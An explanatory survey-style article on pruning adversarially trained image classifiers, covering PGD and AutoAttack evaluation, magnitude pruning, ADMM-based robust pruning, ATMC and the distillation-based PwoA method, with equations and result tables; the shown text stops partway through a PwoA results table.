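# Pruning adversarially trained networks with robustness-aware objectives

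## What pruning a robust network means

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class it has learned. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, often millions of numbers, which are adjusted during training until the answers match the labels on a set of pictures. Researchers working on adversarial robustness try to keep the answers correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to a picture. Researchers working on pruning try to remove most of the weights with little loss of accuracy, so that the network fits into a phone or a car. These aims conflict because the training that makes a classifier robust works best on large networks.

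Weights are usually pruned based on their size alone, while robustness-aware pruning is based on how removing them affects the network's errors under attack. The survey *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 methods that aim to make networks both small and robust, nearly all of them built on adversarial training.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered within a small fixed bound so that the network misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the condition out. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score for class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that the network correctly puts in class $c$. With the measure of distance that most work on robust pruning uses, an altered image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

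$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

The last condition keeps $z$ a valid image, with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value, so the attacker may change every value, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most 8, which a person hardly notices.

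A network's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly when a specified attack alters the images within a specified bound.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pose it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

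$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the training loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change. The quantity in square brackets, averaged over the data, is the robust loss.

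In practice, training alternates between the two jobs. For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the current network, replaces the images with their attacked versions, and takes an ordinary training step on those. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this lowers the min-max objective for smooth functions and exact maxima, even though the worst $\delta$ changes with the weights. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily.

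The attack inside the loop is usually PGD, projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the allowed bound and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves by exactly $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ clips any value that ends up more than $\epsilon$ from the original. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against 7 such steps of size 2 (on the 0 to 255 scale). Their network reached 87.3 per cent clean accuracy and 45.8 per cent robust accuracy against a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary training.

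*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a common variant, the TRADES loss. It adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss on clean inputs, based on the difference between the network's predictions for an input and for its attacked version.

### How to tell whether a network is robust

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. Robust accuracy measured under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust.

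Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein found this too optimistic for many published defences. They traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size $\alpha$, whose best value differs from network to network, and to its use of cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of the network's predictions. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD had been nearly useless, divided its scores by a constant, and got a much more accurate measurement of its robustness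 from the same attack.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives all four:

- a version of PGD that checks its own progress, halves its step size when too few steps raise the loss, and then resumes from the best point so far;
- the same procedure with a different loss, which divides gaps between scores by other gaps between scores, so that rescaling the network has no effect;
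- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works from the network's outputs alone, with a budget of 5,000 queries.

Across the models defended against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the best ordinary PGD setting with cross-entropy loss gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84 per cent. Automatic step sizes lowered that to 54.00, and the new loss to 48.53, so most of the overestimate came from the loss. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, the full ensemble, AutoAttack, gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers. AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that scores more than 120 defences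 with it. A high score does not prove robustness to attacks outside the ensemble, and Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test.

### Pruning and the three-step pipeline

Pruning permanently sets some of a network's weights to zero. A mask $m$ has one entry for each of the $N$ weights, 1 if the weight is kept and 0 if it is removed. The pruned network uses the weights $\theta \odot m$, the entrywise product of the weights $\theta$ and the mask. Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, $1 - k/N$ for a mask with $k$ ones, so a network at 99 per cent sparsity keeps one weight in a hundred.

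Weight pruning removes single weights anywhere in a layer. Filter pruning removes whole filters (the small blocks of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image) and the channels they produce. At equal sparsity, filter pruning reduces accuracy more than weight pruning does, but it leaves a smaller network that ordinary hardware can run more efficiently. With either kind, layer-wise sparsity can be equal, so that every layer loses the same share, or unequal, so that the layers the network depends on most keep more.

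Magnitude pruning, the oldest and simplest rule for choosing the mask, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they contribute least. When applied to filters, it removes those whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. The rule needs no data and almost no computation, and on ordinary networks more elaborate rules have often done little or no better.

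Pruning is normally the second of three steps. Pretraining produces the dense network, pruning sets the mask, and fine-tuning trains the remaining weights to recover the performance lost to pruning. Some methods repeat the last two steps many times, removing a small fraction of the weights each time.

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, examined what happens when this pipeline starts with a robust network. They adversarially trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and removed its smallest weights without any fine-tuning. Robust accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent of its original value at 49 per cent sparsity, and clean accuracy by the same proportion at 59 per cent. Pruning thus reduces robustness slightly sooner than clean accuracy, but the network can lose about half its weights with little loss of either.

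Beyond that point, fine-tuning becomes necessary. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) shrank adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, another common network, without fine-tuning them afterwards. Almost all of them dropped to 10 per cent clean and 10 per cent robust accuracy, which is the same as random guessing among ten classes.

The choice of fine-tuning loss matters as much as whether to fine-tune at all. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training because every step includes an attack, so fine-tuning a pruned robust network on clean images alone would be convenient. Sehwag and colleagues tried this with their VGG-16. The network kept its clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell towards zero over repeated rounds of pruning and fine-tuning. Pruning was not the main cause. In a related test,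 they took a network with provable robustness guarantees and trained it further on clean images without pruning it. Within five passes over the data, the share of test images with a guarantee fell from 51 to 6.5 per cent. By contrast, with matching robust objectives before and after pruning, magnitude pruning to 90 per cent sparsity preserved on average 92.5 per cent of the original robust accuracy.

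That is a respectable result for such a crude rule, and the trouble starts further up. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, applied magnitude pruning with adversarial fine-tuning to a stronger VGG-16, and measured robust accuracy with 50-step PGD:

| Sparsity | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| dense | 82.7 | 51.9 |
| 90% | 78.8 | 47.7 |
| 95% | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| 99% | 63.2 | 34.1 |

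Going from 95 to 99 per cent of weights pruned lowers accuracy more than all the pruning before it. A compact network of the same size as the 99 per cent pruned one, trained adversarially from scratch, did even worse, with 34.4 per cent clean and 24.6 per cent robust accuracy. Starting from a large network therefore helps, but the choice of which weights to keep could be improved.

### The robust pruning problem

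What a better choice would be is easy to write down. Among all masks with at most $k$ ones, find the one whose masked network has the lowest worst-case loss:

$$m^* \in \arg\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N,\ \|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\; x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i).$$

Here $\|m\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in the mask, and the sum runs over the $n$ training images. Ordinary pruning solves the same problem without the inner maximum, so only the loss differs.

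Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a real network because there are too many candidate masks. Even a toy network with 100 weights, of which 10 may stay, has about 17 trillion. Judging the weights separately and adding up the results doesn't work either, because two weights may serve the same function, so that removing either is harmless but removing both is not. When the objective is robustness, scoring even one mask takes a lot of computation, since it requires a new attack on every training image.

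Gradient descent can handle millions of weights, but it can't be applied directly to the mask either, because it works by small adjustments and each mask entry must be exactly 0 or 1. Giving each weight a continuous score and keeping those that score above a threshold doesn't solve the problem, since a small change in a score almost always leaves the mask unchanged. The derivative of the mask with respect to the score is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

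The methods in the literature get round this obstacle in four main ways:

- A constrained solver such as ADMM, which Ye and colleagues use, alternates between adversarial training and a projection that enforces the permitted number of nonzero weights.
- Learned importance scores, the approach of HYDRA, let gradient descent on the robust loss adjust one continuous number per weight, and the weights with the top scores stay.
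- Saliency estimates approximate how much the robust loss would rise if a given weight disappeared, and the cheapest removals go first.
- Regularisation during training adds a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero, so that the eventual cut does less damage.

All of these are approximations, and none comes with a guarantee of finding the best mask. Their value has to show in experiments.

### Why robust networks are harder to prune

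The general argument is that a robust network needs more capacity, meaning the ability to represent complicated functions, and pruning reduces capacity by removing parameters. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the need for capacity with points on a plane. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points. A robust classifier has to separate the small squares around the points, because an attacker can move each point anywhere within its square. A line that passes between the points may cut through many of these squares, so the boundary has to bend around them, which takes more parameters.

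Experiments with networks of different widths support this. Ye and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, from the full width of ResNet-18 down to a sixteenth of it. With ordinary training, going from the widest network to the narrowest reduced clean accuracy from 94.8 to 84.2 per cent, a loss of about a ninth. With adversarial training, it reduced clean accuracy from 82.7 to 57.2 per cent and robust accuracy from 49.3 to 34.4 per cent, both losses of close to a third.

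The effect was stronger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The smallest network reached 98.25 per cent accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, both it and the network twice as wide stayed at 11.35 per cent, on clean and attacked images alike. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure in small networks, which learned to give the same answer for every image.

However, capacity in the strict sense cannot be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues pruned a network four times as wide as the smallest one down to the smallest size, and it reached 96.22 per cent clean and 89.41 per cent robust accuracy. A small robust network therefore exists, but direct training fails to find it. This is encouraging for pruning because it suggests that part of the extra size is needed only during training.

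Ye and colleagues also plotted the weight distributions of VGG-16 at full, half and quarter size, with each size trained once in the ordinary way and once adversarially. At every size, the adversarially trained network had fewer weights at or near zero. Magnitude pruning relies on these weights because removing them has almost no effect on performance. When there are fewer of them, it starts removing weights that matter at a lower sparsity. The evidence consists of histograms for one architecture, so the pattern may not hold for robust networks in general, but it is consistent with the steep losses at 99 per cent sparsity.

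A weight's size may also be the wrong guide to whether it can be pruned. Suppose a classifier computes a single score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ from pixel values $x_i$ and is right whenever the score is positive. An attacker who can shift each pixel value by $\epsilon$ can lower the score by as much as $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If an image has a score of 1.0 and the attacker can subtract 0.95, the classifier is still right by a margin of 0.05. Removing a small weight of 0.1 that sits on a pixel value of 1 lowers the clean score to 0.9, which hardly matters for the clean loss. But it reduces the amount the attacker can subtract by only 0.003 (with $\epsilon = 8/255$), so the score under attack falls to about −0.05. The image is now misclassified under attack, which makes the weight decisive for the robust loss.

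Removing a large weight can also make the classifier more robust. A weight of −2 on a pixel that is black in nearly every image usually contributes nothing to the clean score, but it lets an attacker shift the score by an extra 0.06. Ranking by absolute value would keep this weight and discard the weight of 0.1. The effect of a weight in a deep network can't be calculated this simply, and magnitude is an imperfect guide for ordinary networks too. But if an adversarially trained classifier withstands attack on only half its test images, there are probably many images on which the attack barely succeeds or fails, and small contributions can change the result.

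At 99 per cent sparsity, Sehwag and colleagues compared the weights kept by HYDRA's mask, which was learned from the robust loss, with those that magnitude pruning would have kept. HYDRA also dropped most of the very smallest weights, which partly supports the assumption that small weights matter least. Above that lowest range, however, it removed some large weights and kept smaller ones instead.

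## Pruning and adversarial training solved together with ADMM

In the three-step pipeline, adversarial training ends before the pruning rule picks the weights to remove. The network has not been trained to cope with losing them, so pruning to 99 per cent sparsity does all its damage at once. Ye and colleagues instead train and prune at the same time. They keep two versions of the weights, one that adversarial training adjusts freely and one that always meets the sparsity limit. A penalty pulls the two together over many rounds, which gives the remaining weights a chance to adapt before the surplus ones are permanently removed.

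ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, dates from the 1970s and suits problems that split into two easier parts. Zhang, Ye and colleagues had already used it to prune ordinary networks in *A Systematic DNN Weight Pruning Framework using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2018). They cut AlexNet, an image classifier, to a twenty-first of its weights without losing accuracy, whereas repeated magnitude pruning and retraining had only reached a ninth. Ye and colleagues used the same method but replaced the ordinary loss with the robust one.

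### Giving the constraint its own variable

Write $R(\theta)$ for the robust loss. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights of layer $i$, and let $S_i$ be the set of all settings of that layer with at most $\gamma_i$ non-zero weights. The problem is

$$\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } \theta_i \in S_i \text{ for every layer } i .$$

Ye and colleagues remove the same share of every layer, so $\gamma_i$ is the same fraction of each layer's weights.

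Gradient descent has no way of respecting this constraint, because almost any step away from a sparse setting turns the zeros back into small non-zero numbers. ADMM first moves the constraint into the objective with an indicator function,

$$g_i(\theta_i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \theta_i \in S_i,\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so that minimising $R(\theta) + \sum_i g_i(\theta_i)$ gives the same answer as before. That alone is no help, since an infinite wall has no gradient. The useful move is to give the wall its own copy of the weights, $z$:

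$$\min_{\theta,\, z}\; R(\theta) + \sum_i g_i(z_i) \quad \text{subject to } \theta_i = z_i .$$

The solution is still the same, but each difficulty now involves a different variable. The robust loss depends only on $\theta$ and can be minimized with gradient descent. The sparsity limit applies only to $z$, and for a fixed $\theta$ the best $z$ has an exact formula. The remaining task is to make $\theta$ and $z$ agree.

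The augmented Lagrangian does this by charging for disagreement in two ways:

$$R(\theta) + \sum_i g_i(z_i) + \sum_i \lambda_i^\top(\theta_i - z_i) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \|\theta_i - z_i\|_2^2 .$$

The quadratic term, with strength $\rho > 0$, penalises any gap between a weight and its copy. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ contains one number per weight and adds a charge that grows for as long as the gap lasts. Dividing the multiplier by $\rho$ to get $u_i = \lambda_i/\rho$ and completing the square turns the last two terms into

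$$\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \|\theta_i - z_i + u_i\|_2^2 - \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \|u_i\|_2^2 ,$$

which is the scaled form. Its second sum does not depend on $\theta$ or $z$, so it plays no part when either of them changes.

### The three repeated steps

Each round $k$ updates the weights, the copy and the multiplier in turn.

1. **Adversarial training with a pull towards the copy.**
$$\theta^{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \|\theta_i - z_i^k + u_i^k\|_2^2 .$$
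This is ordinary adversarial training with an extra gradient $\rho(\theta_i - z_i^k + u_i^k)$, which draws each weight towards $z_i^k - u_i^k$.

2. **Projection onto the sparse set.**
$$z_i^{k+1} = \Pi_{S_i}(\theta_i^{k+1} + u_i^k) .$$
The new copy is the point in $S_i$ closest to the sum of the weights and the multiplier.

3. **Multiplier update.**
$$u_i^{k+1} = u_i^k + \theta_i^{k+1} - z_i^{k+1} .$$
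Any remaining gap adds to the multiplier, so the next round's pull is stronger.

Ye and colleagues instead write the multiplier update as $u_i + \rho(\theta_i - z_i)$. This is correct for the unscaled multiplier $\lambda$, but their penalty, $\|\theta_i - z_i + u_i\|_2^2$, requires the scaled one. The equations above use the scaled form, as Zhang and colleagues do. With the published settings, the two updates differ by a factor of a thousand.

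Those settings are 30 rounds and $\rho = 0.001$. For CIFAR-10, the training step uses a PGD attack with 10 steps of size 2/255 and the usual bound of 8/255. Taken literally, the printed algorithm would train for only 30 steps, because it draws one batch of images per round. The real procedure must be longer, and Sehwag and colleagues put its pruning stage at 100 passes over the data.

After a limited number of rounds, $\theta$ only approximates $z$, so the weights due for removal are small but nonzero. Zhang and colleagues therefore finish by keeping the largest entries in each layer of $\theta$, setting the rest to zero and retraining the remaining weights.

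The classical theory of ADMM covers convex problems, but here neither the adversarial training loss nor the sparsity constraint is convex. Averaging the sparse weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, gives (0.5, 0.5), which isn't sparse. Ye and colleagues claim only that a suitable $\rho$ can lead to a local optimum.

### Projecting weights, columns and filters

The user chooses what kind of structure to prune by defining $S_i$ for the projection step. A convolutional layer's weights are indexed by filter $n$, input channel $c$, and the row $h$ and column $w$ within the filter. The following cases differ only in how they define $S_i$, and each has an exact projection.

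- For single weights, $S_i$ allows $\gamma_i$ non-zero entries. The projection keeps the $\gamma_i$ entries of $\theta_i + u_i$ with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.
- For filters, $S_i$ allows $\alpha_i$ filters with any non-zero entry. The projection adds up the squares of all entries of $\theta_i + u_i$ in each filter, keeps the $\alpha_i$ filters with the largest sums and zeroes the rest.
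- For columns, $S_i$ allows $\beta_i$ positions $(c, h, w)$ to be non-zero, and a position is removed from every filter or from none. The projection adds up the squares at each position across all filters and keeps the $\beta_i$ largest sums. The name comes from writing the layer as a matrix with one filter per row, where each position is a column.

Ye and colleagues cite this flexibility as one reason for choosing ADMM, and it let them compare the three types of pruning under the same training procedure. Pruning single weights did best and pruning filters did worst. For single weights, they describe ranking the entries of $\theta_i$ without the multiplier, although their general formula projects $\theta_i + u_i$. The general formula is correct, because only that projection minimises the augmented Lagrangian over $z$.

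### Does ADMM still prune by magnitude?

In *HYDRA*, Sehwag and colleagues object that ADMM pruning inherits the heuristic of magnitude pruning. The projection does keep the largest entries, but of $\theta + u$ rather than of the weights $\theta$ alone. A small example shows how much the multiplier $u$ can change the selection.

In a simple example, a layer has weights (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1), and pruning may keep two of them. The robust loss rises sharply if the second weight changes, so training holds it at −0.2 regardless of the penalty. The other three weights don't affect the loss, so they move where the penalty pulls them. Initially, $u = 0$ and the copy equals the weights.

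| Round | Weights $\theta$ | Ranked values $\theta + u$ | Copy $z$ | New multiplier $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, −0.2, 0, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, −0.1) | (0.9, −0.4, 0.5, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, −0.4, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, 0) | (0.9, −0.6, 0.5, 0) | (0.9, −0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| 4 | (0.9, −0.2, −0.5, 0) | (0.9, −0.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, −0.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

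The first projection keeps 0.9 and 0.5, as magnitude pruning would. The second weight stays at −0.2 while its copy is zero, so its multiplier changes by −0.2 per round. At the third projection, its ranked value is −0.6, which displaces 0.5. The third weight then overshoots to −0.5 for one round and settles at zero, so the method ends with 0.9 and −0.2. The fourth weight started nearly as small as the second but stays pruned because nothing kept it away from zero.

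The example reflects a general property. When the training step reaches its minimum, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel for each weight $j$:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta_j} + \rho\,(\theta_j - z_j + u_j) = 0 .$$

For a weight that the last projection removed, $z_j = 0$, and therefore

$$\theta_j + u_j = -\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta_j} .$$

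The left side is the number that the next projection ranks. A removed weight is therefore ranked by the slope of the robust loss, and its own size has no effect. With $\rho = 0.001$, a slope of only 0.0006 gives the ranked value of 0.6 that brought back the second weight. The objection is therefore too broad for ADMM as the equations define it.

It still holds to some extent in practice, though. The first ranking is by magnitude, and a small weight needs time to overturn it. If training keeps a removed weight at 0.01, its ranked value grows by 0.01 per round and needs 51 rounds to pass 0.5. Ye and colleagues ran 30. The final cut also ranks weights by the size of $\theta$ alone. This is harmless if the rounds have already shrunk the unneeded weights, as they did in the weight distributions that Zhang and colleagues plotted for LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, but it matters if the rounds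 never settle. For example, if the loss also keeps the third weight in the example at 0.5, the copy switches between keeping that weight in two rounds out of three and the second weight in the other. The final cut then keeps the third weight because it is larger.

The misprint also matters here. If the code followed the printed update with $\rho = 0.001$, the second weight's absolute ranked value would reach only about 0.206 after 30 rounds and would need more than 1,500 rounds to exceed 0.5. The projection would then effectively be magnitude pruning. Which version produced the published results cannot be determined from the equations alone.

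One experiment suggests that the multiplier helped. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, Ye and colleagues replaced ADMM with proximal gradient descent, which also enforces sparsity during training but carries no multiplier from round to round. Proximal gradient descent failed at high sparsity, while ADMM gave good results in the same training time. The paper reports no accuracies for this test, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. HYDRA's better results at 99 per cent sparsity don't settle the question either, because HYDRA freezes the weights while it chooses the mask and therefore differs from ADMM in more than the ranking.

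### What the size experiments found

Ye and colleagues compared pruning a large network with training a small one directly, first on MNIST and then on CIFAR-10, where they pruned filters from ResNets. The full ResNet-18 has width 16. Pruning it to width 1 leaves a sixteenth of the filters in each layer, and each remaining filter has a sixteenth of its input channels, so about one weight in 256 remains.

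The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD attack, both in per cent. The middle column comes from an appendix experiment that pruned the trained width-16 network before retraining it adversarially.

| Final width | Trained directly | Cut from 16, then retrained | ADMM from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 60.3 / 36.2 | 64.2 / 38.0 |
| 2 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 69.5 / 42.1 | 71.8 / 42.9 |
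| 4 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.6 / 46.2 | 78.9 / 47.2 |
| 8 | 77.3 / 47.3 | 80.8 / 46.4 | 81.8 / 48.0 |

ADMM does best at every width, and its lead is largest for the smallest network. At width 1, it gains 3.6 points of robust accuracy over direct training. The simpler procedure achieves half of that gain, so the other half comes from pruning and training together. At width 2, the gain is 0.4 points, which could easily be noise, since Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs for these figures.

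With ADMM, the width of the starting network made little difference to the accuracy of the pruned one. ADMM reduced networks of width 2, 4, 8 and 16 to width 1, and all of them ended with between 64.2 and 64.5 per cent clean accuracy and between 37.8 and 38.0 per cent robust accuracy. Pruning and then retraining did just as well from width 2 but got worse from wider starts. The practical advantage of ADMM here is that it works even when pruning is very heavy.

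Ye and colleagues tested whether the lottery ticket hypothesis could explain why direct training fails so often. According to this hypothesis, a pruned network owes its success to the initial values its weights had before training. They gave small MNIST networks initial values taken from larger ones and trained them adversarially without pruning. Six of the ten combinations of sizes did no better than the 11.35 per cent of the earlier failures. They also tried seven standard initialisations with three optimisers on the smallest network. Nineteen of the 21 combinations failed every time, and one of the other two succeeded in only one trial out of ten. Good initial values evidently don't remove the need for a large network during training.

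All the reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic, including those of the baselines, because Ye and colleagues chose which state of each network to report by its loss on the test images. The networks and datasets are also small. In a later re-test with weight pruning, *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024) confirmed good performance at 99 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but found large losses of clean and robust accuracy on the much bigger ImageNet.

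### ATMC: adding factorisation and quantisation

Factorisation and quantisation can also shrink a network. Factorisation replaces a large weight matrix with a product of matrices that take fewer numbers to store, and quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. In *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019) combined both with pruning in a single constrained problem and called the method ATMC, for adversarially trained model compression.

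They write the weight matrix $W$ of each layer as

$$W = UV + C .$$

If $U$ and $V$ are zero, this is ordinary weight pruning of $C$. The product of $U$ and $V$ can describe a matrix with many non-zero entries using only a few numbers. For example, if the rows of a 100 by 100 matrix are all multiples of one another, a product can represent its 10,000 entries with 200 numbers. The term $C$ corrects individual entries that don't fit the pattern.

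With $\theta$ now standing for all the matrices $U$, $V$ and $C$ together, the problem is

$$\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } \sum_l \big(\|U^{(l)}\|_0 + \|V^{(l)}\|_0 + \|C^{(l)}\|_0\big) \le k, \quad \theta \in \mathcal{Q}_b .$$

The sum runs over the layers $l$, so the whole network shares one budget $k$ and the layers can have different sparsities. The set $\mathcal{Q}_b$ allows each matrix at most $2^b$ different non-zero values. With $b = 8$, that is up to 256 values, which are learned during training and need not be evenly spaced.

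Gui and colleagues use ADMM for a different purpose than Ye and colleagues do. Projecting onto either the sparsity limit or $\mathcal{Q}_b$ is easy, but projecting onto both at once is not, so they apply the sparsity limit to $\theta$ and the quantisation limit to a copy $\theta'$. Each round attacks the images, takes a gradient step on $\theta$ and keeps only its $k$ largest entries by magnitude. It then finds $\theta'$ by clustering the entries of $\theta + u$ around $2^b$ values plus a fixed value of zero, much as in k-means, and updates the multiplier with the gap between $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Because ATMC selects entries by magnitude after every gradient step, the objection from Sehwag and colleagues applies better to it than to ADMM pruning of single weights.

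Their CIFAR-10 tests used ResNet-34, a 34-layer relative of ResNet-18. With the bound of 8/255, the clean and robust accuracies were:

| Method | 99.5% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, then adversarial fine-tuning | 73.0 / 45.7 | 55.1 / 34.0 |
| Adversarial training with projection, no factorisation | 75.6 / 48.1 | 55.6 / 35.3 |
| ATMC, 32 bits | 75.7 / 48.8 | 56.8 / 36.1 |
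| ATMC, 8 bits | 74.9 / 48.1 | 55.9 / 35.3 |

The 32-bit quantisation limit has no effect because it allows over four billion different values, far more than the network has weights. The gap between the second and third rows therefore measures the effect of factorisation alone, which is less than one point of robust accuracy. Enforcing sparsity during adversarial training brings the larger gain, as in the ADMM experiments. Factorisation helps more on a deeper network under more extreme pruning. On ResNet-101 at 99.92 per cent sparsity, with the easier bound of 4/255, it raised robust accuracy from 40.2 to 43.5 per cent, while magnitude pruning reached 32.5 per cent.

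Quantisation does little harm by comparison. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the storage for the weights' values to a quarter and lowers robust accuracy by less than a point in the table. Learning the values jointly also helps at extreme sparsity. On SVHN at 99.9 per cent sparsity, ATMC with 8 bits kept 40.3 per cent robust accuracy, while rounding the finished 32-bit network to evenly spaced 8-bit values left 35.3 per cent. However, Gui and colleagues count only the bits for the non-zero values, and a sparse network must also store their positions. They tested robustness using PGD with the same 7 steps as in training, which is a weak test by later standards.

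### PwoA: pruning without adversarial examples

Both methods so far attack the network at every step of pruning. In *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022) start from a robust dense network that someone else has trained and ask whether it can be pruned without further attacks. Fine-tuning on clean images with the ordinary loss destroys robustness, so their method, PwoA, changes the loss.

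It relies on distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Let $T(x)$ be the scores of the robust dense network and $h_\theta(x)$ those of the network under pruning. PwoA divides both by a temperature $\tau$ and converts them into probabilities, written $T^\tau(x)$ and $h_\theta^\tau(x)$. The distillation loss is

$$L_D(\theta) = \tau^2\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta^\tau(x),\, T^\tau(x)\big)\big],$$

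where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A high temperature ($\tau = 30$ here) evens out the probabilities, so the small differences between wrong classes also count. The images are all clean, and the correct labels do not appear in this term at all.

This can preserve robustness partly because the network being pruned starts as an exact copy of the dense one. $L_D$ is therefore zero at first and does not change the weights. Once the sparsity limit starts to alter the outputs, the loss counteracts those changes. Training with the ordinary classification loss instead optimizes for clean accuracy from the first step, which moves the weights away from the robust solution.

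A second term uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. For a batch of $n$ images, its estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X, Z) = (n-1)^{-2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H) .$$

The matrix $K_X$ records how similar each pair of images is, $K_Z$ does the same for a layer's outputs, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The estimate is high when similar images give similar outputs and dissimilar ones do not. With $Z_l$ for the output of layer $l$ and $Y$ for the labels, the penalty is

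$$L_H(\theta) = \lambda_x \sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_l) - \lambda_y \sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_l) .$$

Lowering it makes the layers depend less on the details of the input, which an attacker can manipulate, and more on the label. PwoA minimises $\lambda L_D + L_H$ under the same per-layer sparsity limit as before. It uses the three ADMM steps, with the multiplier in its correct scaled form and $\rho$ increasing from 0.01 to 1. It then fine-tunes the surviving weights with the same loss.

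Jian and colleagues compared several losses by pruning a published WRN-34-10, a wide 34-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Before pruning, the network had 88.2 per cent accuracy on clean images and 54.9 per cent against 20-step PGD attacks.

| Loss used for pruning, clean images only | 75% sparsity | 93.75% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification loss | 93.6 / 0.7 | 92.9 / 0.0 |
| Distillation | 88.7 / 51.0 | 88.3 / 46.3 |
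| Distillation and HSIC penalty | 88.5 / 51.5 | 88.5 / 47.2 |

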